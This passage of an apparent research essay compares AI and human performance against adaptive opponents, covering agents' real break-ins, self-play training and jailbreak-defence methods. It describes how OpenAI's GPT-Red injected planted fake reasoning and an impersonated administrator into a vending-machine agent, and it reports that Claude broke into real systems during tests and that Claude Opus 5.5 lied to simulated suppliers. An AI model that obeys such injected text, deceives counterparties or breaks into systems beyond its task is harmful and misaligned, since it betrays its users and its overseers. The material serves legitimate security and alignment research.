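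In the most serious case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. Another of the three victims was a security company. Anthropic managed to contact two of the organisations before publishing its report, and neither had noticed the break-in.

These break-ins required no human steering, but they also required little skill. Claude used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and found no complex flaws. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during tests that summer, mostly by basic means.

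### Faster and cheaper, but not new

Criminals and government hackers also use agents. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes a ransomware attack in which one hacker had agents do most of the work, including stealing the data and negotiating with the victim.

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September in a post titled *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. According to a summary by Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency said attacks had risen because attackers could combine free or cheap AI models with software originally meant for security testing. It also said that, compared with people who lack such software, agents work faster, search more thoroughly, learn from failures at once and cost little to run.

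*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks disrupted services and others gave the attackers a foothold for later activity. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the agency says good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. This matches the NCSC's earlier forecast that, up to 2027, AI would mostly improve existing techniques.

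The finding shows that agents often succeed because the defender has left something open, not because they have outwitted anyone. This doesn't make them worse than human hackers, who also rely heavily on weak passwords and neglected updates. The agents' conspicuous activity also makes them easy to detect, although the agency warns that future tools may be stealthier. Even easily detected attackers can do well against organisations that don't monitor for intrusions.

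The size of the rise is uncertain. *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (The Record, 2026) reported that earlier in 2026 the NCSC was handling about four nationally significant incidents a week, roughly the same rate as the previous October. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later the NCSC announced the marked rise since September.

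These statements can all be true. Some attackers may have switched to agents for attacks they would have carried out anyway, so AI-assisted attacks could rise faster than attacks overall. Victims may also take weeks to discover and report an intrusion.

The November finding describes what attackers did that autumn, mostly with tools that anyone can get. The strongest models may be able to do more. In December the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which says that progress in leading models changes the risks for every organisation.

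### The missing failures

Successful break-ins make news but most failed attacks leave no public record, so it is hard to judge an attacker's skill from reported incidents, especially when the attacker can easily make many attempts.

Suppose an attack has a 0.5% chance of succeeding against any one company. A human crew with time to try 50 companies has a 22% chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.995^50). AI agents that try 1,000 companies have a 99% chance, and on average they get into five, 20 times as many as the human crew. The rise in AI-assisted attacks could therefore come entirely from attackers trying more targets, with no improvement in skill per attempt.

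Attackers also choose their targets. Someone who wants money can scan thousands of companies and focus on those with an obvious flaw, so a high success rate may reflect weak targets more than the attacker's skill. A spy who needs one ministry's files has less choice, but can still look for the ministry's weakest supplier. Cathedral's agents got into Anthropic in much the same way. They needed only one way in, so their days of failed attempts on Anthropic's own software did not affect the outcome.

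A few published cases include the number of targets as well as the number of successes. Yildirim describes one in which a hacker used agents based on DeepSeek and Claude Code over several weeks.

| Operation | Targets | Break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign with Claude, 2025 | About 30 | A handful |
| One hacker using DeepSeek and Claude Code, 2026 | More than 1,200 websites | More than 100 |
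| One of Claude's unintended attacks, 2026 | About 9,000 scanned | 1 |

The hacker succeeded against about 8% of the websites, and Claude's test run succeeded against about 0.01% of the systems it scanned, but this doesn't mean that the hacker's agents were better. Scanning a system takes much less effort than attacking it. The model in that run also stopped after it realised it had entered a real system, so it might have broken into others if it had continued. The spies picked valuable organisations, which probably had better defences than the average website.

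Anthropic's 141,006 test runs can't be used as the denominator for a success rate either, because nearly all of them were attempts at artificial exercises rather than failed attacks on real companies.

Even if only successes are reported, a single real break-in refutes the claim that agents succeed only against artificial targets, and several independent cases show that the first was not a fluke. But hackers were breaking into companies long before language models existed, so a break-in doesn't show how AI compares with skilled people. To find out, a company could invite human and AI teams to attack the same systems for the same number of hours, then publish every attempt, including the failures. Bug bounty programmes already have the targets and rules for such a comparison.

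Incident reports miss successful break-ins as well as failed ones. The two organisations that Anthropic contacted after its tests learned of the break-ins only because Anthropic had searched its own records. In the espionage case, Anthropic could see only what the attackers did with Claude. When attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers, no AI company has a record to search, and an intrusion that the victim doesn't notice may never be discovered.

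## Self-play and reinforcement learning against adaptive opponents

The programs that mastered poker, Go and StarCraft II learned largely by playing against themselves. Researchers now train language models in similar ways, to improve their play and make them harder to trick. A model usually gets better against the opponents it trains with. Doing better against people, or against an attacker trained to beat the finished model, is harder.

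### Fictitious play

In the simplest form of self-play, each new copy of a program learns to beat the previous copy. In rock-paper-scissors, if the first copy always plays rock, the second learns to play paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. Anyone who knows which copy they face can win every round. But the average play across copies approaches the equilibrium, because each move appears once in every three copies.

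The average matches the equilibrium only because every win is worth the same. If a win with rock scored 2 points instead of 1, and the loser lost 2, the equilibrium would be to play paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. The copies would still follow the same circle, so their average would stay at a third for each move, and an opponent who always played rock would gain a third of a point per round, on average, against that mix.

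Fictitious play solves this problem by responding to all the earlier copies instead of only the latest:

1. The learner starts with any move.
2. It counts how often it has played each move so far.
3. It finds the move that would score best against an opponent who plays the moves with those frequencies.
4. It plays that move, updates the counts and repeats.

In the modified game, a learner that starts with rock plays paper three times, then scissors twice and rock twice. If it switches moves whenever two are equally good, it then repeats a cycle of four papers, two scissors and two rocks, so its average mix of moves approaches the equilibrium. An opponent could win at most 0.1 points per round against that average after 10 rounds, and 0.01 after 100.

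Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages approach equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies. As with counterfactual regret minimisation, the result applies to the average, but the learner's latest move is still completely predictable.

### Population methods

Large games have far too many strategies to count in this way. Population methods instead keep a small set of trained strategies and add to it. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, describe a widely used version called PSRO:

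1. Play every strategy in the set against every other and record the average scores.
2. Treat the choice of strategy as a small game and calculate its equilibrium, which gives the probability of using each member of the set.
3. Train a new strategy to beat an opponent who picks from the set with those probabilities.
4. Add the new strategy and repeat.

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, if the set contains only rock, the first addition is paper, which beats rock. The equilibrium of the game limited to rock and paper is to play paper every time, so the next addition is scissors. Once the set contains all three, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no new strategy can beat it.

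AlphaStar's league was a more elaborate population of this kind. Step 3 is the weak point because training may not find the best response, so a population can look finished when a strategy that beats it still exists.

### Where the guarantee stops

Equilibrium play guarantees protection only in two-player zero-sum games. Suppose three people each secretly choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them a point. If all three choose at random, they are in equilibrium and each has an average score of zero. But if two of them always choose heads, even without coordinating, the player who chooses at random differs from them half the time and loses an average of one point per round.

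Self-play can also fail when players' interests partly align. Two copies of a driving program meeting on a narrow road might both learn to move to their left. They would pass each other safely in every practice run, then collide with a human driver who moves to the right. Cicero's designers kept its predictions close to human play to avoid this kind of problem in Diplomacy.

*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) tested how well self-play prepares a language model to play with people. The researchers used GPT-3.5, now a very old model, in a game about dividing books, hats and balls. Each player privately knows what the items are worth to them, and both score zero if they can't agree. In each of up to ten rounds of training, the model played 500 games against itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those with above-average scores.

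| Version of the game | Score with a copy, before and after | Score with people, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Both players receive the combined score | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
| Each player keeps their own score | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |

The improvement carried over to people, but most of it came from learning to play properly. In the second version, training raised the share of games in which the model reached a valid agreement from 7% to 96% with its copy and from 13% to 77% with people. Liao and colleagues found no sign that it had learned negotiation tactics. GPT-4 scored 8.8 and 4.3 with a copy of itself without any of this training, so a current model would probably gain much less.

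In a third version, each player's score was their own total minus the other's, which made the game zero-sum. This is the only version the theory covers, yet self-play didn't improve the model against GPT-4. The model got better at reaching agreements with itself but routinely failed to agree with people. The theory assumes a model able to represent the best strategy and enough training, and a few thousand games are far from enough, so this result doesn't contradict it.

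### Practice partners and rewards

Practice against people is expensive. Liao and colleagues paid about 60 people an average of $37.50 each to play a total of 1,175 games, or roughly $2 a game. At that price, a million games would cost about $2 million, and OpenAI Five needed far more practice than that. A second language model is a cheaper partner, but the model being trained may just learn its partner's quirks. A copy of the same model also shares its blind spots, as copies of KataGo did.

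Rewards are also harder to measure outside games. A poker hand ends with an exact score, but it may take months to learn whether a business deal was good. Attacks on agents are hard to score automatically. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that no single grader covers all the goals an attacker might have in indirect prompt injection.

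### Self-play on text games

Games with simple rules avoid most of these problems. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had small language models play both sides of tic-tac-toe, three-card Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. Training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely.

One seat may have an advantage, so the researchers compared each result with the recent average for that game and seat. If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages +0.4, for example, a win (+1) counts as +0.6 and a loss (−1) as −1.4. Without this adjustment, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning before it moved.

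The main aim was to improve reasoning outside games. For Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, the average score on eight tests of mathematics and general knowledge rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised the average only to 39.7%.

The benefit for competitive play is less clear. Liu and colleagues tested the model against Gemini 2.0 Flash, an opponent it had not faced in training. The table shows its average win rates over the three training games and three new ones. "Standard instruction training" refers to the version of Qwen3-4B that its developer trained to follow instructions.

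| Version of Qwen3-4B | Training games | New games |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 18% | 19% |
| After self-play | 47% | 72% |
| Standard instruction training instead | 49% | 66% |

Self-play helped against an unfamiliar opponent, but standard instruction training helped about as much. Before self-play, the model won fewer games of tic-tac-toe than a player making random moves, so part of the improvement probably came from learning to follow the rules. Gemini also did not search for weaknesses, and no people played. Measuring exploitability in Kuhn poker would be a more demanding test and easy to run, because the game is small enough for researchers to calculate exploitability exactly.

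### Training an attacker and a defender together

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used self-play to defend against jailbreaks. Its method, Self-RedTeam, gives one model both roles. As the attacker, the model rewrites a harmful request to look innocent or a harmless one to look suspicious. As the defender, it answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A second model judges the answer, and the defender earns points for avoiding harm, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The attacker earns the opposite score. Including harmless requests stops the defender from winning by refusing everything.

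The researchers prove that in a simplified version of this game, a defender at equilibrium gives a safe answer to every prompt. The defender can always score zero by refusing, so at equilibrium it must average at least zero. If any prompt led to a score below zero, the attacker could do better by always sending that prompt, so the players wouldn't be at equilibrium. The proof covers only what the judge counts as harmful, and the researchers acknowledge that training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium.

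They then tested three Qwen2.5 models against attack methods that the models hadn't trained against. PAIR revises its prompt after seeing each answer, AutoDAN searches for effective prompts automatically, and X-Teaming plans a conversation over several turns. The table shows attack success rates before and after training.

| Attack method | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
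| PAIR | 30% → 15% | 31% → 19% | 22% → 11% |
| AutoDAN | 52% → 45% | 56% → 34% | 17% → 11% |
| X-Teaming | 88% → 62% | 88% → 80% | 76% → 66% |

The defence therefore carried over only partly to new adaptive attackers. X-Teaming still succeeded most of the time, perhaps because Self-RedTeam trained on single messages rather than conversations.

Self-play, in which the attacker kept learning, also worked better than training on fixed attacks. On one set of disguised harmful requests, the largest model's failure rate fell from 74% to 51% with fixed attacks and to 37% with self-play. On another set, the two methods were about equal. The attacker also benefited from a changing opponent. When it trained against a defender that never changed, 86% of its attacks used the same tactic, compared with at most 30% for any tactic in self-play.

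### OpenAI's GPT-Red

GPT-Red is an automated attacker, and a much larger project than the one OpenAI built earlier for its Atlas browser. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, report that training it took about as much computing as the reinforcement learning for one of the company's recent production models. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained against many defending models that were learning at the same time. Each practice attack follows these steps:

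1. The software chooses a defending model, an ordinary task and one piece of outside material that GPT-Red may change, such as an email.
2. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as making the defender send a password file to a stranger. It can try drafts on the defender and see how it responds.
3. GPT-Red submits a final attack, and automatic checks reject it if it breaks the rules.
4. The defender works on the task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack succeeds, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the task.

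Early attacks told the defender to ignore its instructions. Later ones imitated the defender's private reasoning, and the defender continued the planted reasoning as if it were its own.

The attacking models sometimes exploited the scoring instead. In one early experiment, the defender's instructions banned Unicode symbols. An attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the checking program counted the Chinese characters as a violation.

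As in Self-RedTeam, the variety of attacks depended on the opponents. Attackers facing only one defender often settled on a narrow range. When an early version trained against nine different models, it tailored its attacks to each one, and many of those attacks failed against the others.

GPT-Red also successfully attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50. It also got the agent to order a new item worth over $100, offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. Against GPT-5.1 in the scenarios from the 2025 prompt-injection contest, it found more successful attacks than the human contestants had. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still think of kinds of attack that it would miss.

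OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as an earlier model on its hardest test of direct prompt injection. According to The Hacker News (2026), the earlier model was GPT-5.5, released four months before. Wallace and colleagues give more detail:

- The rate at which GPT-5.6 resisted fake-reasoning attacks was 95.9%, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1.
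- On tasks and types of attack kept out of its training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks.
- GPT-Red's success rate in the contest scenarios fell below 4%.
- None of the human attacks from the contest worked when the researchers replayed them.

These are large improvements, but the last result is weak evidence because replaying attacks that people wrote for older models can miss a new model's weaknesses.

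The GPT-Red result is more convincing because GPT-Red could revise each attack based on GPT-5.6's response. However, GPT-5.6 had trained on that attacker's methods. In Go, defences that stopped old attackers still failed against newly trained ones. Wallace and colleagues don't report training a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6. Testing the model against such an attacker and a new group of human attackers would show how much of the improvement lasts.

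*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind also fine-tuned Gemini on attacks and tested Gemini 2.5 against adaptive attackers. Gemini 2.5 Pro still had the highest attack success rate of the 13 models in the later public contest. The contest didn't include a version without the extra training, so its results can't show how much the training helped.

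### Exploiting weak poker players

In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker program to exploit weak opponents' habits while still playing soundly against strong ones. The program plays Kuhn poker and Leduc Hold'em. Part of its neural network processes the record of all earlier hands against the same opponent.

It trained against a league of its strongest past copies, a wider selection of past copies, and weak players that the researchers wrote by hand. One weak player raised almost every time, and another nearly always folded.

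The researchers then tested the program against weak players, both familiar and new. They also hid the record of earlier hands to see how much it mattered. Results are in big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100).

| Game and opponents | With the record | Without the record |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc, familiar players | 110 | 54 |
| Leduc, new players | 116 | 52 |
| Kuhn, familiar players | 38 | 9 |
| Kuhn, new players | 10 | 3 |

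Hiding the record cut the winnings in Leduc by about half, which is good evidence that the program was adapting to its opponents. The adaptation also worked against new players, though some were close variants of familiar ones. The program nearly broke even against an equilibrium player in Leduc.

That last result doesn't show that the program is hard to exploit, as the earlier bluffing example showed. An opponent could also exploit the program's adaptation by folding to every raise for 50 hands, until the program bluffs constantly, and then starting to call. One of the new Kuhn players did switch between wild betting and constant folding every 50 hands, but it did so regardless of how the program responded. Murgoci and colleagues didn't train an opponent to set such traps or test the program against people.

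An experiment that involved no training shows that success against fixed styles of play can carry over poorly to other opponents. In *SAGE*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a language model equilibrium advice, an estimate of its opponent's style and lessons from earlier games. In Leduc poker, this agent won an average of 1.14 chips per game against six fixed styles, while a simpler agent with only the equilibrium advice won 0.95. But when the two played each other, the simpler agent won by an average of 2.97 chips per game. They played only 60 games, but the agent with the extra information won just 8% of them, so bad luck probably doesn't explain the result.

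### Language models that write the player

A language model can also write a program to play for it. Hennes and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro for step 3 of the population method, in place of training a neural network to beat the current mixture of opponents. The model read the opponents' code or a description of how they played, then wrote a program in response.

They tested the resulting programs in 1,000-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against 43 programs, most of them from past competitions. The hardest version to beat won by 50 points on average, and its worst result was a 25-point loss. When the model received no information about its opponents, its program won by 135 points on average but lost one match-up by 614.

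In Leduc, the best version won an average of 49 chips per 100 hands against three test opponents, compared with 40 for a near-equilibrium strategy. Most of its advantage came against a player who never folded, because the program learned to stop bluffing and bet only strong hands. It lost 4.4 chips per 100 hands to the near-equilibrium strategy, and Hennes and colleagues use that loss as an approximate measure of exploitability. But this is only the worst result against three opponents, and an opponent designed to beat the program might win far more.

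*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote and repeatedly revised search programs for 50 games, with each generation competing against earlier champions. At medium and high difficulty, specialist programs for games such as chess and Go still won nearly every game against the programs Gemini wrote.

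The researchers also calculated exact exploitability in three small games, including Leduc. The new search method was much less exploitable than a standard one, and needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many simulated games to match its results. Adding written advice on choosing moves and judging positions lowered exploitability in Leduc further, to 0.91. But when the model also wrote code to guess the opponent's cards from their actions, exploitability rose to 1.21. An opponent can choose actions that make such guesses wrong.

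In Leduc's usual scoring, a player who never bets and folds to every bet has an exploitability of 1.0, because a perfect opponent wins that player's one-chip forced bet every hand. The version that tried to guess its opponent's cards was therefore easier to exploit than that player.

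## Is the gap built in or a product of training?

The table compares the nine cases. A cheap simulator is software in which a system can play millions of practice rounds at low cost.

| Case | Rules | Cheap simulator | Sides | Did opponents adapt? | AI's role | Result | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | Fixed | Yes | 2 or 6 | Yes, for 20 days against Libratus | Both | Purpose-built programs beat professionals; language models lose to a near-equilibrium program | Language models improving fast |
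| StarCraft II and Dota 2 | Fixed | Yes | 2 | They had little time | Both | Purpose-built programs at or near the top; language models far below | No repeated test of language models |
| Go | Fixed | Yes | 2 | Yes, through training | Defence | KataGo beats people in normal play but loses to trained attackers | Defences stop old attacks, not new ones |
| Diplomacy and similar games | Fixed moves, free talk | For moves only | Usually 4 to 7 | They had little time | Both | Cicero beat most people; general models lost badly at So Long Sucker | Unknown against people |
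| Hacking contests | Fixed puzzles | Yes | Many teams | No | Attack | Near the top at easier contests, behind the best teams at hard ones | Improving fast |
| Defending a live network | Open, within contest rules | Partly | 2 per network | Yes | Defence | Middle of the student field | Up one place in a year |
| Shops and bargaining | Open | No | Many | Yes | Mostly defence | Customers talked the shop into giving everything away | Better, but models and rules changed together |
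| Prompt injection | Open | Partly | User, agent and attacker | Yes | Defence | Every model fails sometimes | Failure rates falling in matched tests |
| Real break-ins | Open | Partly | 2 | Seldom | Attack | Several successes, unknown number of failures | More attacks, mostly by old methods |

AI's clearest wins come where the rules are fixed, practice is easy to repeat and a computer can score the result. Those conditions help only systems that have practiced. Language models play poker and StarCraft II under much the same rules as Pluribus and AlphaStar did, but they are still well behind the best programs.

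Go is an exception to the pattern, because KataGo had all of these advantages and still lost most of its games to attackers trained against it. The break-ins are an exception in the other direction, since agents got into real companies they hadn't practised on, though usually through old weaknesses and with nobody watching.

AI also looks better at attack than at defence, but the nine cases can't show that the difference is real, because defenders seldom reacted to AI attackers, while attackers nearly always adapted to AI defenders. In one experiment that partly separates the AI's role from its opponent's reactions, a Claude attacker captured all six flags on a small simulated network, but none once another agent was defending it. So attacking may also be hard for AI when somebody resists.

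### Grading the text instead of the reaction

Ankit Maloo, who works on reinforcement learning for AI agents, thinks the gap starts with what developers reward. Human raters judge a model's answer on its own, not by what the recipient does next, and they like answers that are polite, balanced and cooperative.

In Maloo's example, a chatbot drafts a message asking a busy designer to review some files. It writes that there is no rush, which sounds considerate, but she sorts her requests by urgency, so this one goes to the bottom of the pile. A colleague who knew her would ask for 15 minutes before Friday and say what the problem is.

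In a negotiation, an opponent can exploit the same habits. According to Maloo, models give ground to aggressive opening offers, read ambiguity charitably, believe bluffs, and don't adapt while the other side tests them. Maloo argues that telling a model to be tough helps only a little, because it is then tough in the same way every time.

The cases partly support this. The newsroom shopkeeper believed forged board minutes, and GPT-6 Astra rarely varied its play in card games where it should have. But the coffee sellers in Microsoft's experiment resisted extreme opening offers. Attackers also did much worse against defending models that could remember the exchange, so models can adjust to an opponent if the developer lets them keep a record.

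### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Maloo also argues that text leaves out most of the skill. An investor's published thesis doesn't include how much they bet, how they timed the purchase to avoid tipping off rivals, or what they would do if they were wrong. A model that learns from such documents learns how people talk about strategy but not how they carry it out. Maloo calls this a "permanent handicap", then concedes that models could catch up by brute force, though less efficiently than people do.

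Libratus learned poker through practice rather than from text and beat four specialists, so practice can teach what books leave out, at least in a game with a simulator. Language models also fail to use the poker knowledge that books contain. Three leading models lost roughly half as much when given rules written by poker experts, with software to pick out the relevant ones.

Go is awkward for another part of the essay. Maloo says that in games like chess and Go, playing yourself is equivalent to playing anyone, because the best move doesn't depend on the opponent. That holds for a perfect player. KataGo isn't perfect, and its practice games against itself didn't teach it to defend a ring of stones. Meanwhile Libratus, in the supposedly harder kind of game, withstood professionals who spent 20 days looking for weaknesses. (KataGo's attacker had about a million games, so it was a much more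 thorough search.)

Maloo proposes a different training loop, in which developers place models among self-interested agents that probe and react, then grade the models on what they achieved. Maloo's essay therefore mostly supports the view that the gap comes from training, although it also refers to a permanent handicap.

The remedy is hard to apply because, as Maloo acknowledges, nobody knows whether an email was a good move until the negotiation closes. Barak and Edelman explain in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* why late rewards make learning hard. Suppose a model gets a reward only after H steps, and each step has a probability p of leading to a dead end. The chance of reaching the reward is then (1 − p)^H. If p is 1%, the model reaches it 37% of the time in a 100-step task and 0.004% of the time in a 1,000-step task. A game program can return to an earlier position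 and try something else, which a negotiator can't do.

AlphaStar learned from wins and losses in games of thousands of actions, so this kind of training can work on long tasks. But it needed to imitate human games first.

### A target that doesn't learn

A language model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, usually stay fixed until the developer releases an update, so even a thousand attacks don't change them. People are exploitable too, as Maloo admits in a footnote, but they learn from being exploited over a career.

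Barak and Edelman expected many of AI's basic abilities to be fixed during training, because a system sees far less data on the job than in training. They estimate that a worker reads or hears about 2 million tokens a year, so a trillion tokens of training is as much as a worker would take in over 500,000 years (their essay says 5 million, apparently an arithmetic slip).

How much this helps attackers depends on how quickly the developer responds. Suppose an attacker needs A days to find a working attack, the developer needs D days to fix the weakness, and the attacker then starts again. The system is vulnerable for

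D / (A + D)

of the time. If finding an attack takes 10 days, a developer who needs 90 days to fix it leaves the system vulnerable 90% of the time. A developer who fixes it in one day reduces that to 9%. Libratus, which revised its strategy overnight, was close to the one-day case, while four months separated GPT-5.5 from GPT-5.6.

Developers therefore choose to freeze a system's weights, and they could let it keep learning during use instead. But that would also be risky, because attackers can supply some of what it learns from. The newsroom shopkeeper gave in after a reporter sent it more than 140 messages, even though its weights never changed.

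### One trick, many copies

People who think the gap is exaggerated point out that humans are gullible. At the collegiate contest, for instance, attackers posing as organisers talked a team into giving them a password. The usual reply is that every copy of a model falls for the same trick, whereas one that fools one person may not fool the next.

Suppose any trick fools 1% of clerks, and 1% of tricks fool a particular model. An attacker who sends one trick to 1,000 clerks fools about ten. A trick sent to 1,000 identical copies of the model fools all of them or none, which also averages ten. But with the model, the attacker can test tricks on a private copy first and send only one that works.

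Real copies are less uniform. Models choose their words partly at random, and in one benchmark, replayed attacks worked 67% of the time against the same model. Small differences between versions can also matter. *Human games*, a page by the researchers who attacked KataGo, reports that their attacker transferred poorly to other versions of the program. Prompt injections transfer better, and those that beat Claude Opus 4.5 beat other models 44% to 81% of the time.

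Identical copies also help the defender, because one update repairs them all, whereas a company has to warn its clerks individually and some will forget. Still, the argument from copying is probably the most durable one for a lasting gap, because copying one model millions of times is a large part of what makes AI cheap, and developers are unlikely to stop. The argument implies that each weakness can do more damage, but not that models have more weaknesses than people.

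### Can a cheap specialist break any finite system?

*The Hawk Effect* links the collapse of strong game programs to their finite capacity. No-limit poker shows how this could work. The game has so many possible situations that any program has to treat many different ones alike, and it will choose the wrong move in some of them. An attacker only has to find one of those situations and steer the game there.

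But a system isn't exploitable just because it is finite. A one-line program that picks rock, paper or scissors at random can't be beaten on average. The risk arises when the game is far too large for the player to master, as Go and email are for humans and AI alike.

The argument also can't show that the specialist will need little training. One of the attackers that beat the defended Go programs had more than four times as much training as its target.

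### Evidence that the gap is temporary

Language models have improved quickly at some contests, apparently without special training for them. GPT-5.5 lost about a tenth as much as GPT-4 to the same poker program. Developers rarely disclose everything they train on, so the training may have included some poker practice. Instructions can also help. In a simulated peer review, one extra paragraph of instructions stopped an attack that used forged scores. This fix is hard to explain if the weakness lies in the network's design, although the same paragraph did nothing to protect a password.

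The agreeable manner that Maloo describes also comes from training, and developers could change it. Models with this manner can still be ruthless, as when Claude Opus 5.5 lied to its simulated suppliers to get lower prices. Training against an automated attacker has made GPT models much more resistant to one type of prompt injection.

The harder problem is making a model suspicious of the right people. Suppose one customer in 1,000 is a cheat, and a shopkeeper agent catches 99% of cheats but wrongly turns away 1% of honest customers. It turns away about ten honest people for every cheat it catches. More training can improve both figures, but it can't remove the trade-off between catching cheats and serving honest customers while their requests look alike. Human shopkeepers face the same trade-off.

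Go still provides the main evidence against expecting training to close the gap soon. Even though the game favors the defender, KataGo remained vulnerable to new attacks similar to the known ones it had trained against.

### Strategy, persuasion and the wider debate

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman expected AI to overtake people at hacking and engineering but to gain much less of an advantage at long-term strategy. They reasoned that events involving many people over many years become unpredictable however clever the planner is. They doubted that a firm run entirely by AI would have a large advantage over one with a human chief executive and AI engineers.

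They cite Swedish army test scores, which averaged 6.7 for heads of companies with at least 250 employees and 7.4 for doctors, and infer that raw cognitive skill matters less at the top of a company. That inference is shaky, because boards choose executives for many reasons, and differences among people are weak evidence about a machine far outside the human range. AI's hacking results fit their prediction. Its losses in shops don't test the prediction, because bad prices and gullibility caused them within weeks, long before events would become too unpredictable for anyone to succeed. More recently, Barak (2026), in *State of AI safety*, described capabilities as still improving exponentially while problems with adversarial robustness persist.

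*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the testable prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests, because people are already close to the limit of what's possible. Narayanan and Kapoor think machines win at chess because of speed, which seldom matters elsewhere.

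The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI was more persuasive than human experts who had chosen their issues, researched them, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human speed and length. Speed therefore mattered a lot, and people using AI to persuade others would have little reason to slow it down.

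These experiments only partly test the prediction. They measured views on policy and donations to charity, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected that people often give to charity willingly. The AI also won mainly by supplying more information faster, which doesn't require the insight into other people that Maloo says models lack.

Critics go further. *AI is not normal technology* argues that events have disproved, or soon will disprove, the predictions about forecasting and persuasion, and the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that superintelligence is close to impossible. The framework's originators have since qualified it. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) says the framework holds unless something like self-improving AI breaks the pattern. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology (2026), notes that attackers don't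 have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so the danger depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from it.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. This gap could explain much of the table even if opponents played no role. Poker hands and hacking puzzles have clear scores, while the quality of a business deal is hard to judge. AI agents have also failed at open-ended research, where they faced no opponent but expert reviewers rejected their papers. However, adaptive attackers still succeed in Go, which has an exact score, and at prompt injection, even though programs can check many injections automatically. Difficulty in scoring is therefore probably only part of the explanation.

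Researchers also disagree about whether AI needs experience of the outside world. *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026), a paper on Google DeepMind's website, warns that developers train agents as if the world stayed the same, although deploying an agent changes how others behave. By contrast, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reports in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, thinks even a system trained entirely inside a data center could leave people with very little chance of competing with it. Both could be right, because a data center can hold thousands of different agents that react to one another.
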